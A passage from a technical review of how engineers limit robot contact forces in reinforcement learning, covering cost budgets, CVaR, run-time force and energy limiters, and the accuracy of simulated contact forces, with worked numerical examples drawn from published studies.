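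Developers can choose a better cost, but each choice has a weakness. If they count only newtons above 10 N, the average cost is 4.9 N, and the policy passes with a budget of 5 N. If they count the share of attempts that exceed 10 N, the policy passes with a budget of 1%, and would still pass if the one bad attempt peaked at 5,000 N. A budget of zero for newtons above the limit would rule out the blow, but the average cost could then never be below the budget, so λ could rise but never fall. A few random movements during exploration would keep pushing λ up until the policy avoided contact.

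*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) classifies constraints by whether they limit an expected value or the probability of an event, and by whether they apply to one moment or to a whole attempt. For contact force, a limit on probability controls how often the robot exceeds the threshold, while a limit on an expected value also partly accounts for how far the robot exceeds it. Neither limit alone controls the worst-case force.

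In *ContactRL* (2025), Mulkana, Yu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick small objects from a person's palm and compared their own method with Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that works with a cost budget. Of the three methods tested, the constrained algorithm had the lowest mean force, 6.09 N, but the highest rate of violations, with 2.41% of attempts above 50 N. The standard deviation of its force was 44 N, about seven times the mean, which suggests a few very hard contacts. The paper doesn't state the cost budget, so the result may reflect the settings more than the algorithm.

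The same trade can happen within a single attempt. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a budget for the total cost lets a policy exceed the force limit at impact and make up for it afterwards. Their robot is a simulated spacecraft that grasps tumbling debris between two arms. One hard blow could break the debris or send it drifting away, and being gentle afterwards wouldn't undo that.

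### Ending the episode on a violation

One way to prevent this trade is to cut off all further reward as soon as the robot exceeds the limit. A peg policy that jams its part in the first second would then lose any reward it could have earned in the other nine seconds. *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations", 2024) explains why this simple version can impair learning. Early in training, nearly every attempt breaks some limit, so the policy rarely gets far enough to reach success and learn from it. It also never learns to recover from a violation, because every attempt ends there.

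The method in *CaT* makes the cut-off a matter of probability, which grows with the size of the violation:

δ = p_max × min(1, c / c_max)

Here c is the amount by which the force exceeds its limit, c_max is a running average of the largest violations in recent training, and p_max is the highest probability the developer allows. If the force is 10 N too high, recent violations have reached 40 N and p_max is 0.5, then δ is 0.125, and the policy loses, on average, one eighth of the reward from that step onwards. The simulated robot carries on, so it can still learn to recover. If there are several limits, only the highest δ counts.

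The loss occurs at the moment of impact, and gentle behaviour later cannot cancel it. c_max shrinks as the policy improves and its violations become smaller, so a 2 N excess that caused little loss at the start of training can later cause as much as a 20 N excess once did.

When p_max is 1, the formula above removes all later reward only if a violation is as large as c_max. The 10 N excess in the example would still leave three quarters of the reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) nevertheless describes a constraint with this setting as "hard", meaning that any violation removes all later reward, so that the policy can't trade violations for success.

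Even a complete cut-off removes only the reward the policy could still have collected. A hard shove near the end of an attempt, when little reward remains, is therefore barely penalized. If the remaining steps would bring more penalties than rewards, ending the attempt increases the policy's total reward. Developers who use this method have to make sure that continuing always brings more reward than penalty.

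The running average c_max causes another problem when a task has several phases. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues noticed it because their spacecraft has to move quickly while it approaches the debris and hold almost still while it squeezes, so a single speed limit would be either too strict for the approach or too loose for the grasp. If they set the limit for the grasp, the approach produces huge violations that drive c_max up, and the small violations during the grasp become negligible by comparison. With a force limit, if one phase regularly produces violations of 200 N, a 5 N excess in a delicate phase gives a δ of at most 0.025.

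Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve this by using two limits, each with its own c_max. A loose limit applies all the time, and a tight one applies only during contact. A policy trained this way succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials while staying within its contact-force limits, and a version with a single limit failed as they had predicted. They haven't tested the method on a physical robot. Using two limits might also solve the snap-fit problem in *FORGE*, where the robot should be gentle until the buckle is aligned.

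### Costs that count the tail

Another approach keeps the budget but applies it to the worst attempts instead of all of them. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines two measures for this purpose, both of which capture rare events better than a mean does. Value-at-risk is a percentile, such as the force that only 5% of attempts exceed. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst share of attempts, such as the worst 5%. Applied to the 100 attempts with one 500 N blow, the measures give very different answers:

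| Measure of peak force | Value | Within a 10 N budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.95 N | Yes |
| 99th percentile | 5 N | Yes |
| Average of the worst 5% | 104 N | No |
| Average of the worst 1% | 500 N | No |
| Maximum | 500 N | No |

The percentile misses the blow completely, because it depends only on where the worst 1% begins. CVaR includes the blow and also reflects how hard it was. For a cost C and a worst share α, it can be written as

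CVaR = min over x of { x + E[max(0, C − x)] / α }

With α at 0.05, the minimum in this example is at x = 5 N. The one bad attempt exceeds x by 495 N, or 4.95 N averaged over all 100 attempts. Dividing by 0.05 gives 99 N, and adding x gives 104 N. The formula is useful in training because the algorithm can adjust x along with the policy and doesn't have to sort the attempts.

Zeng and Dixit used the mirror image of this measure to train a four-legged robot. They maximised the return, or total reward from an attempt, averaged over all attempts, while requiring the average return in the worst attempts to stay above a set level. In their main comparison, the worst attempts were the quarter with the lowest returns. They trained several policies, each with a different share of attempts counted as the worst, and let the robot choose among them while walking, based on the return each one achieved.

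In simulated environments that weren't used in training, the policies' returns were nearly twice as high as a standard method's, both on average and in the worst cases. Zeng and Dixit also tested the policies on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, on unfamiliar terrain. They report that training for bad cases improved the robot's success there, and that it settled on the best policy within two minutes.

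This is evidence that training on the tail can work on a real robot, but the project used the tail of the return, not of contact force. None of its reward terms measures contact force, so a robot that stamped its feet could have had excellent worst-case returns. The required level also rose with the policy's own results during training, instead of being a fixed safety limit. That is a good way to keep improving the policy, but it doesn't show whether the result is acceptable. For contact force, developers would have to replace the return with a force cost and set the limit from what the part or person can bear.

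They would also need enough bad attempts to learn from. Zeng and Dixit simulated 2,048 robots at a time, so in a round of one attempt per robot, the worst 1% is about 20 attempts. A blow that occurs once in 100,000 attempts would be missing from most rounds, and the policy would learn nothing about it from those rounds.

### A reward for touching a hand gently

The handover robot of Mulkana and colleagues uses a gripper to pick up objects such as screws from a person's open palm, so some contact with the hand is hard to avoid. They chose 50 N as the limit for safe contact, based on earlier literature rather than on what their own participants could bear. In training, the hand was a flat plate with a mass of 0.5 kg.

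Their reward gives 500 when the gripper reaches the object. It also includes a force term, which they write as two cases, one for contact forces up to 50 N and one for forces above it. Both cases simplify to the same expression:

force term = 50 − F

In the final version this term has a weight of 2. A contact at 10 N therefore scores 500 + 2 × 40 = 580, leaving aside smaller terms for smooth motion and a well-timed approach. A contact at 50 N scores 500, one at 100 N scores 400, and the total reaches zero only at 300 N. The policy therefore gets a far higher reward for hitting the hand with 100 N than for not reaching the object at all. This is the same problem as in the peg example.

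Because the expression is the same on both sides of 50 N, the limit has no special effect on learning. Reducing the force by 1 N adds 2 to the reward, whether the force is 20 N or 200 N. If the developers had set the limit at 30 N, every contact would have earned 40 less, and the difference between a gentle contact and a hard one would have stayed the same. The penalty in *FORGE* does not apply to forces below the threshold. Rewarding ever lower force suits a handover, where contact with the palm is a by-product, but not a task that depends on squeezing.

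In simulation, a policy with no force term exceeded 50 N in 52% of attempts. Adding the term with a weight of 1 reduced this to 13%. The final version, with a weight of 2 and the terms for motion and approach, exceeded 50 N in 0.2% of attempts, and its median peak force was below 10 N. It completed about 87% of its attempts, compared with 56% for an algorithm that uses a Lagrange multiplier and 33% for Constrained Policy Optimization.

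The algorithm with the multiplier had the same 0.2% violation rate as *ContactRL*, so *ContactRL*'s advantage over it was in completing the task. However, Mulkana and colleagues report a single violation in 1,000 attempts, which would be 0.1% rather than 0.2%. With only one event, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

They then tested the policy on a real UR3e, a small industrial arm, with twelve participants. Each participant offered five objects in two positions, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. A sensor at the robot's wrist measured the force perpendicular to the palm, which stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95% of them. Most peaks were below 3 N. Cylinders and screws led to higher forces than cubes. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests for these differences fit eight participants instead of twelve, and the paper doesn't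 explain why.

The participants may have contributed to the gentleness. Mulkana and colleagues had asked them to be careful, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot complete the pickup, which a distracted worker might not do. In a separate test without people, only half of the arm's movements ended within a centimetre of the target. The researchers write that the hand adjustments didn't affect the force measurements, but they also found clear differences in force between participants, which they attribute partly to how people held their hands.

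In all 360 handovers, the robot also had a run-time limit that slowed the gripper whenever its kinetic energy would have exceeded 0.3 J. Mulkana and colleagues added the limit because their simulations showed that the policy alone couldn't guarantee safety once its actions included some randomness. They didn't test the policy with people without the limit, so the low forces reflect the combined effect of both.

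## Force limits enforced outside the policy

The 0.3 J limit in the handover trials was a run-time limit, meaning it was enforced outside the policy. The policy proposes an action, and software or hardware between the policy and the motors weakens it if necessary. Because a run-time limit doesn't depend on what the network has learned, it can protect a connector or a wrist from the first day of training, when the policy's actions are close to random.

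### Clipping the distance to the target

The simplest run-time limit is a maximum distance between the gripper and its target. This distance multiplied by the gain gives the greatest steady force, which is 12 N for 2 cm at 600 N/m. If the policy puts the target half a metre inside a table, the software moves it back to 2 cm from the gripper. The software has to repeat this at every control step, because someone who pushes the gripper away from a fixed target increases the distance and therefore the force. If the policy can also choose the gain, the gain needs a maximum too.

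Impacts can still exceed 12 N, because the contact also has to stop the arm's moving mass. Suppose that mass is 3 kg and the damping is 49 N·s/m, as in the peg task. With the target always 2 cm ahead, the arm speeds up until the damper cancels the spring's 12 N, at about 0.24 m/s. When it hits something, the impact force peaks at roughly

F_peak = v × √(m × k_s)

where v is the speed, m the moving mass and k_s the combined stiffness of the gripper and the surface. On a hard surface with a k_s of 100,000 N/m, the peak is about 130 N, eleven times the steady limit. On foam with a k_s of 1,000 N/m, the impact contributes only about 13 N.

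The force on the hard surface peaks about 9 ms after first contact, too soon for the controller to prevent it. A policy that makes 15 decisions a second may not make its next one until 67 ms after contact. A 1,000 Hz controller runs eight or nine steps before the peak, but the sensor still needs time to register the force and the motors need time to change their torque. Developers therefore have to slow the arm before contact, make it lighter or pad it. To keep the peak below 50 N in this example, the arm would have to approach at no more than 9 cm/s.

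### A limit that shrinks on contact

A fixed clip also restricts the arm while it moves through the air, where strong commands do no harm and save time. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a limit that is large in free motion and shrinks on contact. The limit was used while training a UR3e arm to insert industrial connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. The policy learned on the real robot, so a bad action could have broken a connector. The policy makes ten decisions a second, and an impedance controller running at 500 Hz turns them into forces. The limit applies to those forces before they reach the robot's own force controller.

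Each axis has its own limit, which depends on the contact force measured along it:

F_lim = F_max × α(F_meas)

α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min) × e^(−F/θ)

F_max is the limit without contact, here 30 N. As the measured force F_meas rises, α falls from 1 towards α_min, and θ determines how quickly it falls.

To calculate where the force settles, Stranghöner and colleagues assume rigid contact, in which the force measured at the next step equals the force commanded now. If the policy keeps asking for more than the limit allows, each limit becomes the next measured force. The force stops changing when it reaches the fixed point F*, where

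F* = F_max × α(F*)

θ and α_min were chosen so that F* is 5 N. Suppose α_min is 0.15, θ is 1.27 N and the policy constantly commands 20 N. The first measured force is 20 N, which lowers the limit to 4.50 N. The following values are 5.24, 4.91 and 5.03 N, and the force settles at 5 N. A command of 3 N is not reduced.

The force settles only if a 1 N change in the measured force near the fixed point changes the limit by less than 1 N. With an α_min of zero and a θ of 2.79 N, the fixed point is still 5 N, but a 1 N change there moves the limit by 1.8 N. Under the same 20 N command, the force would then alternate between 20 N and almost nothing, and the arm would hammer on the part.

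Stranghöner and colleagues tested the real robot by commanding 20 N against a rigid stop 20 times. The measured force settled to within 1 N of the 5 N target after 0.3 seconds on average, and then varied with a standard deviation of 0.37 N. This supports the calculation for steady contact. But the limit stays at 30 N until the sensor registers contact, and the assumption of rigid contact leaves out the moving mass that causes the impact peak. The limits apply to each axis separately, so a contact at 5 N along all three axes has a total force of 8.7 N.

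The larger limit in free motion made the robot easier to use. People steering it to record demonstrations succeeded every time and took 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 90% of attempts and 5.2 seconds with a fixed clip on the distance to the target. After three hours of training, the policy inserted the connector in all 20 test attempts. During this training, which was separate from the collision test, an operator could take over at any moment, so the limit wasn't the robot's only protection.

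### Detecting a collision and yielding

A force sensor at the wrist doesn't register a collision at the elbow. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (Zhu, Kang and Chen, 2022) states that no earlier reinforcement-learning work had limited the force of such collisions. Previous methods tried to avoid them, which requires precise knowledge of everything around the arm.

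The framework detects collisions from joint motion. A calculation called a momentum observer compares the arm's momentum with the momentum the motor torques should have produced, and attributes the difference to outside contact. The framework subtracts the effect of contact at the hand, which a wrist sensor measures, so that the robot doesn't mistake its own task for a collision. If more than 1.5 N·m remains at any joint, the arm switches to a controller that yields.

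The arm can yield without interrupting its task because it has seven joints, one more than it needs to position and orient the hand. This lets the elbow move while the hand stays where it is. The ordinary controller uses this freedom to hold the arm in a preferred posture, but the yielding controller stops pushing towards that posture in the direction of the contact.

Zhu and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to wipe ink off a whiteboard and ran it on a real Franka Panda, a seven-jointed research arm. The hand pressed with at most about 5 N while wiping. When they put a piece of black styrofoam on the board, which the policy had never encountered, the policy sent the arm to the right, into a plastic water bottle that one of the researchers was holding. With the yielding controller, the bottle kept its shape and the estimated joint torque from the contact stayed below 5 N·m. With the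 ordinary controller, the arm pushed nearly three times as hard and dented the bottle, and the estimated torque reached 10 N·m.

The yielding controller reduces a sustained push more than the first blow. Zhu and colleagues kept the observer's gain low, at 1.5, to prevent jitter. If that is 1.5 per second, as their equation implies, a sudden contact torque of 10 N·m takes about 0.11 seconds to reach the 1.5 N·m threshold, long after a hard impact has peaked. Because the threshold is a torque, sensitivity depends on where the contact is. A push half a metre from a joint reaches the threshold at 3 N, but a push 5 cm from the joint needs 30 N.

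### Limits on energy and power

Energy limits restrict in advance how much energy the arm can put into a collision. They are related to passivity, the property of never giving out more energy than has been stored or received. An ordinary spring is passive, but a robot that changes its own stiffness may not be. If the gripper is 3 cm from its target, raising the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m increases the energy in the virtual spring from 0.135 to 0.45 J, and the motors supply the difference. A policy that does this repeatedly can make the arm vibrate against a surface with growing force.

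A common safeguard is an energy tank, a running account in software of the energy the controller may still spend. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, combined one with a policy that adjusts a whole smooth trajectory, called a movement primitive, instead of choosing each small motion separately. At every step, their software calculates the power p of the command, which is force times speed, and multiplies the command by

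γ = min(1, P_max / p, E / (p × Δt))

P_max is the power limit, E is the energy left in the tank, and Δt is the length of a step, here 0.01 seconds. The software then subtracts the energy spent, γ × p × Δt, from the tank. Suppose the policy commands 40 N while the hand moves at 0.25 m/s, which is 10 W. A power limit of 5 W halves the force to 20 N. If the tank has 0.02 J left, it can supply 2 W for one step, and the force drops to 8 N. As written, the rule never refills the tank, because it subtracts the absolute value of the power even when something pushes the robot back.

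A power limit restricts force least when the robot moves slowly. A limit of 5 W allows 5 N at 1 m/s, 50 N at 10 cm/s and 500 N at 1 cm/s. At rest the power is zero, so the limit allows any force. An arm could slowly clamp a hand against a table without exceeding its energy limits. Clipping the distance to the target does limit the force of a slow squeeze, so the two methods complement each other.

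Huang and colleagues tested their method on a real Franka arm that had to slide a cylinder through a maze one metre long, guided only by touch. They compared it with a policy that chose each small motion separately and had the same tank:

| Measure on the real maze | Movement primitives | Separate motions |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 89% | 60% |
| Wrist force, 95th percentile | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
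| Progress within the time limit | 70% | 76% |

Both policies used the tank, so the lower force is due to the smoother trajectories. Both also exceeded the power limit at times, probably because the rule scales the power of the commanded force, while the test used the measured force, which includes impacts.

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, give clearer evidence that a robot can stay within an energy limit and still exceed a force limit. In another maze task, they used a tank holding 6 J, from which the controller could draw at most 0.5 W. Across simulated tests of 100 runs each, no policy broke the energy limits while this layer was on, but one policy exceeded the 40 N force limit twice. They also note that energy flows only when the arm moves. A stationary arm with its target 3 cm inside a wall could therefore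 raise its stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m, and its force from 9 to 30 N, without drawing on the tank.

Zhang and colleagues ran each of four policies three times on the real arm with the layer on. The three policies that had learned to save energy completed every run. The fourth, trained without energy constraints, failed once. The researchers attribute this failure largely to the policy's aggressive use of energy and very high force at a turn. They also write that no run violated the force constraint, so the force at the turn may have been below 40 N.

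They left the layer off during training because a layer that corrects unsafe actions also hides their consequences from the policy, which is then less likely to learn to avoid them. Unsafe actions do no damage in simulation, but on real hardware the limit has to be on from the start, so the policy may come to rely on it. If a policy commands 20 N because a limiter has always reduced this to 5 N, it will push with 20 N as soon as someone removes the limiter.

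### Predicting a violation

The passivity work builds on *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024), which predicts force-limit violations to try to prevent them. It uses three neural networks. A task policy proposes a movement of up to 3 cm in each of two directions and two stiffnesses between 300 and 1,000 N/m. A safety critic estimates from the force readings how likely this action is to break the force limit. If the estimated risk is above 0.7, a recovery policy replaces the action with a safer one.

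The critic learns to predict

risk = c + (1 − c) × 0.65 × (risk of the next action)

where c is 1 if the force limit is broken and 0 otherwise. If c refers to the result of the current action, an action certain to break the limit at once has a risk of 1, and an action certain to lead to a violation one step later has a risk of 0.65. With a threshold of 0.7, even a perfect critic would therefore intervene mainly at the last moment.

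Before training the task policy, Zhang and colleagues recorded 40,018 movements in a simulated maze, most of them in random directions and likely to hit a wall. Only 185 broke the force limit, so the critic started with few examples of the violations it had to predict. In the main training, heavy balls blocked part of the maze, and the robot had to push them aside without vision.

With the stiffness fixed at 300 N/m, the arm had the fewest violations but got stuck at the balls. The full method had the next fewest and learned to stiffen in the direction of travel while staying soft sideways. It exceeded the force limit during training, though less often than a version without the recovery policy. After training, the policy completed 100 simulated runs without a violation.

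On a real arm, with piles of bolts as obstacles, the policy succeeded in four of five trials. After retraining with noise added to its observations, it succeeded in six of six. In a maze with a different shape, it stayed within the force limit but didn't find the exit. Zhang and colleagues report the number of violations but not the peak forces. Their limit was below 40 N, and they raised it to 40 N in their later work on passivity.

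The critic and the recovery policy are outside the task policy, but they are learned too, and either can be wrong. The limits on movement and stiffness set a firmer bound. If the arm moves along one axis, its spring can push with at most 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 N, whatever the critic predicts. The same network was trained in simulation, as were the policies of Zhu, Huang and their colleagues. Of these methods, only *SHaRe-RL*'s limit was in use while a policy explored on real hardware.

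### A learned protective layer

The company Neuromeka took this approach further in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* by training a policy solely to carry out commands gently. This reflex policy receives a target for the hand from a script, a person or another policy, and sends adjusted targets to the joints 50 times a second. If a command would push the hand deep into an object, the reflex policy should keep the joint targets near the surface.

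The policy learned in simulation from three artificial contacts: a spring that pulls the hand, a plane that pushes back and a rail that allows motion along one line. The simulator calculates how far the hand could follow the command before the steady force passed a threshold, and rewards the policy for reaching that point. For a plane with a stiffness of 500 N/m and a threshold of 10 N, that point is 2 cm below the surface, even if the command is 5 cm below. An excess-force penalty like the one in *FORGE* discourages higher forces.

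In one experiment, a two-armed humanoid had to lift a 1 kg box while a script commanded its hands to positions between 7.5 and 17.5 cm inside the box. The reflex policy, trained with a threshold of 2 N, lifted the box at all five depths. A conventional controller that sent the commanded positions straight to the joints lifted it at four, but at 17.5 cm the arms vibrated strongly and the lift failed. In simulation, the force on each palm stayed at or below 2 N with the reflex policy and rose with depth under the conventional controller. Palm forces on the real robot were not measured because it had no force sensors.

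The box also had a latch on each side that rested on the robot's hands. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, two hands pressing with 2 N each can hold only 2 N by friction, about a fifth of the box's weight, so the latches carried most of the load. The result therefore doesn't show that the reflex policy could lift a box without latches, which would need at least 9.8 N from each hand.

The second experiment involved a 12 mm peg and a hole with a tolerance of 0.02 mm. The researchers trained one insertion policy to send commands through the reflex policy and another to send them through the conventional controller. They ran 50 trials for each size of error in the estimated position of the hole:

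| Error in hole position | Success with reflex policy | Success with conventional controller | Mean force with reflex policy | Mean force with conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 58% | 22% | 7.4 N | 18.9 N |
| 2 mm | 56% | 18% | 7.6 N | 17.4 N |
| 5 mm | 36% | 0% | 6.8 N | – |

With a 9 mm error, the reflex policy still succeeded in 42% of trials. Each layer had its own insertion policy, so the comparison is between two complete systems, but it is good evidence that a learned layer can make contact gentler and more successful.

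This doesn't guarantee that forces stay below the threshold. The insertion policy worked with a threshold of 10 N, but the highest peak was 40 N with the reflex policy and 74 N with the conventional controller. The researchers estimated these forces from motor currents after removing spikes that lasted one or two readings, so the real peaks may have been higher.

A penalty in training changes what a network tends to do in the contacts it practised, but it doesn't restrict what the network can output in other contacts. A metal peg jamming in a tight hole is a different contact from a smooth virtual rail. Across both controllers and both tolerances tested on the real arm, 285 of the 294 failed insertions jammed after the peg had entered the hole.

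Developers could combine the two approaches by clipping the reflex policy's outputs at a fixed limit outside the network. These outputs are offsets from the current joint angles, and in the box experiment each joint had a stiffness of 20 N·m per radian. Clipping the offsets to 0.2 radians would therefore limit the spring torque at each joint to 4 N·m, even if the network failed completely. Impacts could still exert more force than this torque would produce.

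### When the task needs more force

These limits can stop a robot from doing work that requires high force. An arm limited to 5 N can't close the snap-fit buckle that needs 15 N, and the soft arm in the maze couldn't get past the balls. Zhang (2026), first author of *SRL-VIC*, warns in the doctoral thesis *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* that run-time filters can impair performance if they intervene too often. Huang and colleagues observed this with their comparison policy, whose jerky movements became hesitant because they kept triggering the energy tank. They also acknowledge that a tank with a fixed budget can be too conservative.

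The objection is strong against a single limit for the whole task, but developers can vary the limit with the phase of the task and the direction of the force. For the buckle, they could allow 5 N in every direction during the search, then 18 N along the axis of insertion once the tongue is 3 mm inside the socket. If the buckle hasn't closed after a second, the limit could return to 5 N. A finger covering the socket would keep the tongue out, so the limit would stay at 5 N.

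This protection is only as good as whatever decides that the phase has changed. The existing systems leave that decision to very different things:

| System | What changes | What triggers the change | Possible result of a wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranghöner and colleagues | Force limit on each axis | Measured contact force | A sensor stuck at zero leaves the limit at 30 N |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whether the arm yields | Estimated joint torque | The arm keeps pushing after an undetected collision |
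| *SRL-VIC* | Stiffness of the arm | Task policy | The arm stiffens against something fragile |
| Reflex policy, surface following | Whether the hand yields | Estimated contact force above 1 N | The hand follows its command into the surface |
| Reflex policy, peg insertion | Whether the hand yields | Insertion policy | The hand follows its command into the rim |

The last arrangement is the hardest to trust. The reflex policy has an input that tells it whether to yield to contact or follow the command exactly, and in the peg task the insertion policy sets this input. If pushing stiffly brings more reward, the insertion policy can learn to switch off the layer meant to restrain it. This may be harmless when the layer only improves performance. If a person's safety depends on the layer, the mechanism that sets the input should use measurements the policy can't influence and be as reliable as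 any other safety function. In the simulated surface-following tests, a simple force rule set the input instead, and the force stayed below 7.5 N for about 95% of the contact time.

Developers also have to choose what happens when the trigger is uncertain. For the buckle, the lower limit is the safe choice, because the worst outcome is an open buckle. But a robot carrying a smooth 1 kg box needs 9.8 N from each hand the whole way. If the limiter fell back to 5 N after a sensor fault, the robot would drop the box, possibly on someone's foot. The safer response is to hold the current grip, stop moving, and then lower the box slowly. The limiter then has to detect that the robot is holding something, which total contact force alone can't establish.

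## Testing contact forces in simulation

Developers can test a robot's policy and its run-time limits in thousands of simulated contacts before the robot touches a real part or person. The calculated force in each contact depends on simulator settings, which engineers often choose to make the simulation run faster. A simulation can reproduce a robot's movements well and still get its contact forces wrong.

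### How a simulator calculates contact

A simulator advances in small time steps. At each step, it finds the shapes that touch or overlap, calculates the forces between them and moves everything forward a little.

Some simulators treat each contact as a stiff spring. They let two objects overlap slightly and push them apart harder the deeper they overlap. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, describe the rule in a simulator called Drake:

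force = k × depth × (1 + b × closing speed)

Here k is the contact stiffness, and b determines how much energy the contact absorbs. At a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, two resting objects that overlap by 1 mm push each other apart with 10 N. Real objects also deform slightly under load, but the simulated stiffness matches theirs only if someone has measured the real stiffness.

Other simulators treat objects as rigid and compute forces that satisfy several conditions at once. Objects must not overlap, contacts can push but not pull, and separating objects exert no force on each other. Friction can't exceed the pressing force times the friction coefficient. A solver starts with a guess at the forces and improves it until the conditions nearly hold or it reaches its iteration limit.

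Exact solutions are slow to compute, so most simulators relax some of the conditions. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) compares the effects by rebuilding the solvers of several simulators in one framework. One relaxation, used by the popular simulator MuJoCo, lets sliding objects push on each other across a small gap. The gap equals the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With steps of 8 ms and a friction coefficient of 0.5, a peg sliding at 0.1 m/s would float 0.4 mm from the wall, which is more than the 0.25 mm of clearance on each side in the *FORGE* peg task. MuJoCo also makes every contact slightly soft. Le Lidec and colleagues write that this softness has no physical purpose and only makes the calculation easier.

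The conditions can also have more than one solution. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a horizontal pull on a cube held in place by friction, some solvers produced sideways forces at its corners that stretched the cube and cancelled each other out. These solvers handle one contact at a time, as the default solvers of several physics engines do. The cube correctly stayed still, so checking its motion would not have revealed the false forces. *Experimental Validation of Contact Dynamics for In-Hand Manipulation* (2017), a study of objects moving within a robot's grip, found no simple mapping from motion to force, with forces varying by as much as 20%.

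### One impact, several peak forces

Suppose a gripper with 2 kg of moving mass hits a surface at 0.5 m/s. Without damping, the impact formula given earlier, F_peak = v × √(m × k), gives a peak force of 71 N for a contact stiffness of 10,000 N/m and 707 N for 1,000,000 N/m. The impulse that stops the gripper is 2 × 0.5 = 1 N·s in both cases, but it is delivered over 22 ms in the softer contact and 2.2 ms in the stiffer one. A rebound adds to the impulse by an amount that depends mainly on how much energy the contact absorbs. The gripper's speed after the impact depends on the impulse, so simulations with the two stiffnesses would look nearly the same on video.

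It is hard to infer contact stiffness from motion. Acosta and colleagues fitted three simulators, Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, to 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. After fitting, the average error in the cube's position was 13.5% of its width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo. Above a certain stiffness, making the contacts stiffer hardly changed the accuracy. When they simulated landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot, the stiffness setting in MuJoCo made almost no difference.

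They conclude that developers don't need to identify contact parameters extensively. This is reasonable for predicting motion, which they compared with reality. But even if contact stiffnesses of 10,000 and 100,000 N/m reproduce a toss equally well, their peak forces differ by a factor of about three. MuJoCo also produced longer contacts with lower peaks than the other two simulators.

The time step also changes the peak force. A solver for rigid objects calculates the impulse in each step, and dividing this by the length of the step gives the force. If the solver stops the 2 kg gripper within one step, the force is 1,000 N with a step of 1 ms and 200 N with a step of 5 ms. With spring-like contacts, a longer step can instead make the force too high. In a step of 1/120 of a second, the gripper can move 4.2 mm into a surface before the simulator detects any overlap. At a stiffness of 1,000,000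 N/m, the simplest calculation would then produce more than 4,000 N, about six times the correct peak. Softer contacts avoid such errors, which is one reason developers use them.

The simulated forces in a steady grip can depend on the numerical integration method. In *GS-Playground* (2026), a simulated robot lifted a cube and held it still, so the upward force on the cube should have equalled its weight. With the same robot model and time step, MuJoCo's average error was 1.74 N using the Euler method and 0.00004 N using FastImplicit. The robot kept hold of the cube both times, so a test that checked only for dropped cubes would have missed the difference.

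Developers can also miss a force peak when they average the results. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* bases its excess-force penalty on the mean force over each policy decision, which covers three simulation steps. A force of 30 N in one step and zero in the other two therefore counts as 10 N. An acceptance test should record the highest force at every simulation step, along with the settings that produced it.

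### Comparing simulated and measured forces

*Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a real robot finger with a simulated one in MuJoCo. The real finger tapped three times on a flat surface fitted with a force sensor. The simulated finger followed the same commands from the same starting position, with the same controller gains and motor limit. The root-mean-square error between the real and simulated forces, an average that gives large differences more weight, was 5.3 N.

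That is a large error for this robot, which grips boxes with a target force of 6 N per finger. Cha and colleagues therefore used real measurements to train the software that estimates the force on each finger. Their comparison doesn't show how small the error could be, because it covers only one finger and one sequence of taps, and they did not adjust the simulated contact to match the real surface.

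*LABIT* (2026), a benchmark for industrial assembly, lists reasons why simulated contact forces differ from real ones. A part that sits a millimetre from its simulated position makes first contact on a different surface, which changes the direction of the force. A slightly crooked grip adds sideways forces that are missing from the simulation. Simulations also often use standard values for stiffness, damping and friction instead of measured ones. The simulation still reproduced the timing and rough size of the contact forces, which is enough to compare versions of a policy during development.

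The motors are another source of error. The January version of *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a project on a multi-fingered hand, mentions friction and slack in the gears, delays, and an uncertain relation between a motor's current and its torque. Because of these effects, the same command can produce a different force on the real hand than in simulation.

Calibration can reduce the gap between real and simulated contact forces. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) applied known forces to real and simulated fingertips to relate current, torque and contact force. Its July version reports that the distributions of real and simulated forces were highly similar, but similar distributions don't guarantee that the two forces match at each moment. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with multipanda_ros2* (2026), updating the simulation with data from a real arm cut the error in external force by nearly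 half on a task with constant contact. When two arms lifted a box together, the simulation's errors differed markedly between the left and right arms, so each robot may need its own calibration.

Plausible simulated forces are weaker evidence of accuracy than forces that match real measurements. *Factory* (2022), which introduced simulation methods that *FORGE* later used, compared the fingertip forces of a simulated robot turning a nut with those of people using a wrench. The robot's forces fell in the middle of the human range, although its reward did not include force. This makes a gross error in the simulated forces less likely, but the people used a different tool, and the researchers left extreme outliers out of the plot, which would be the most important results in a safety test.

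### Policies that exploit the simulator

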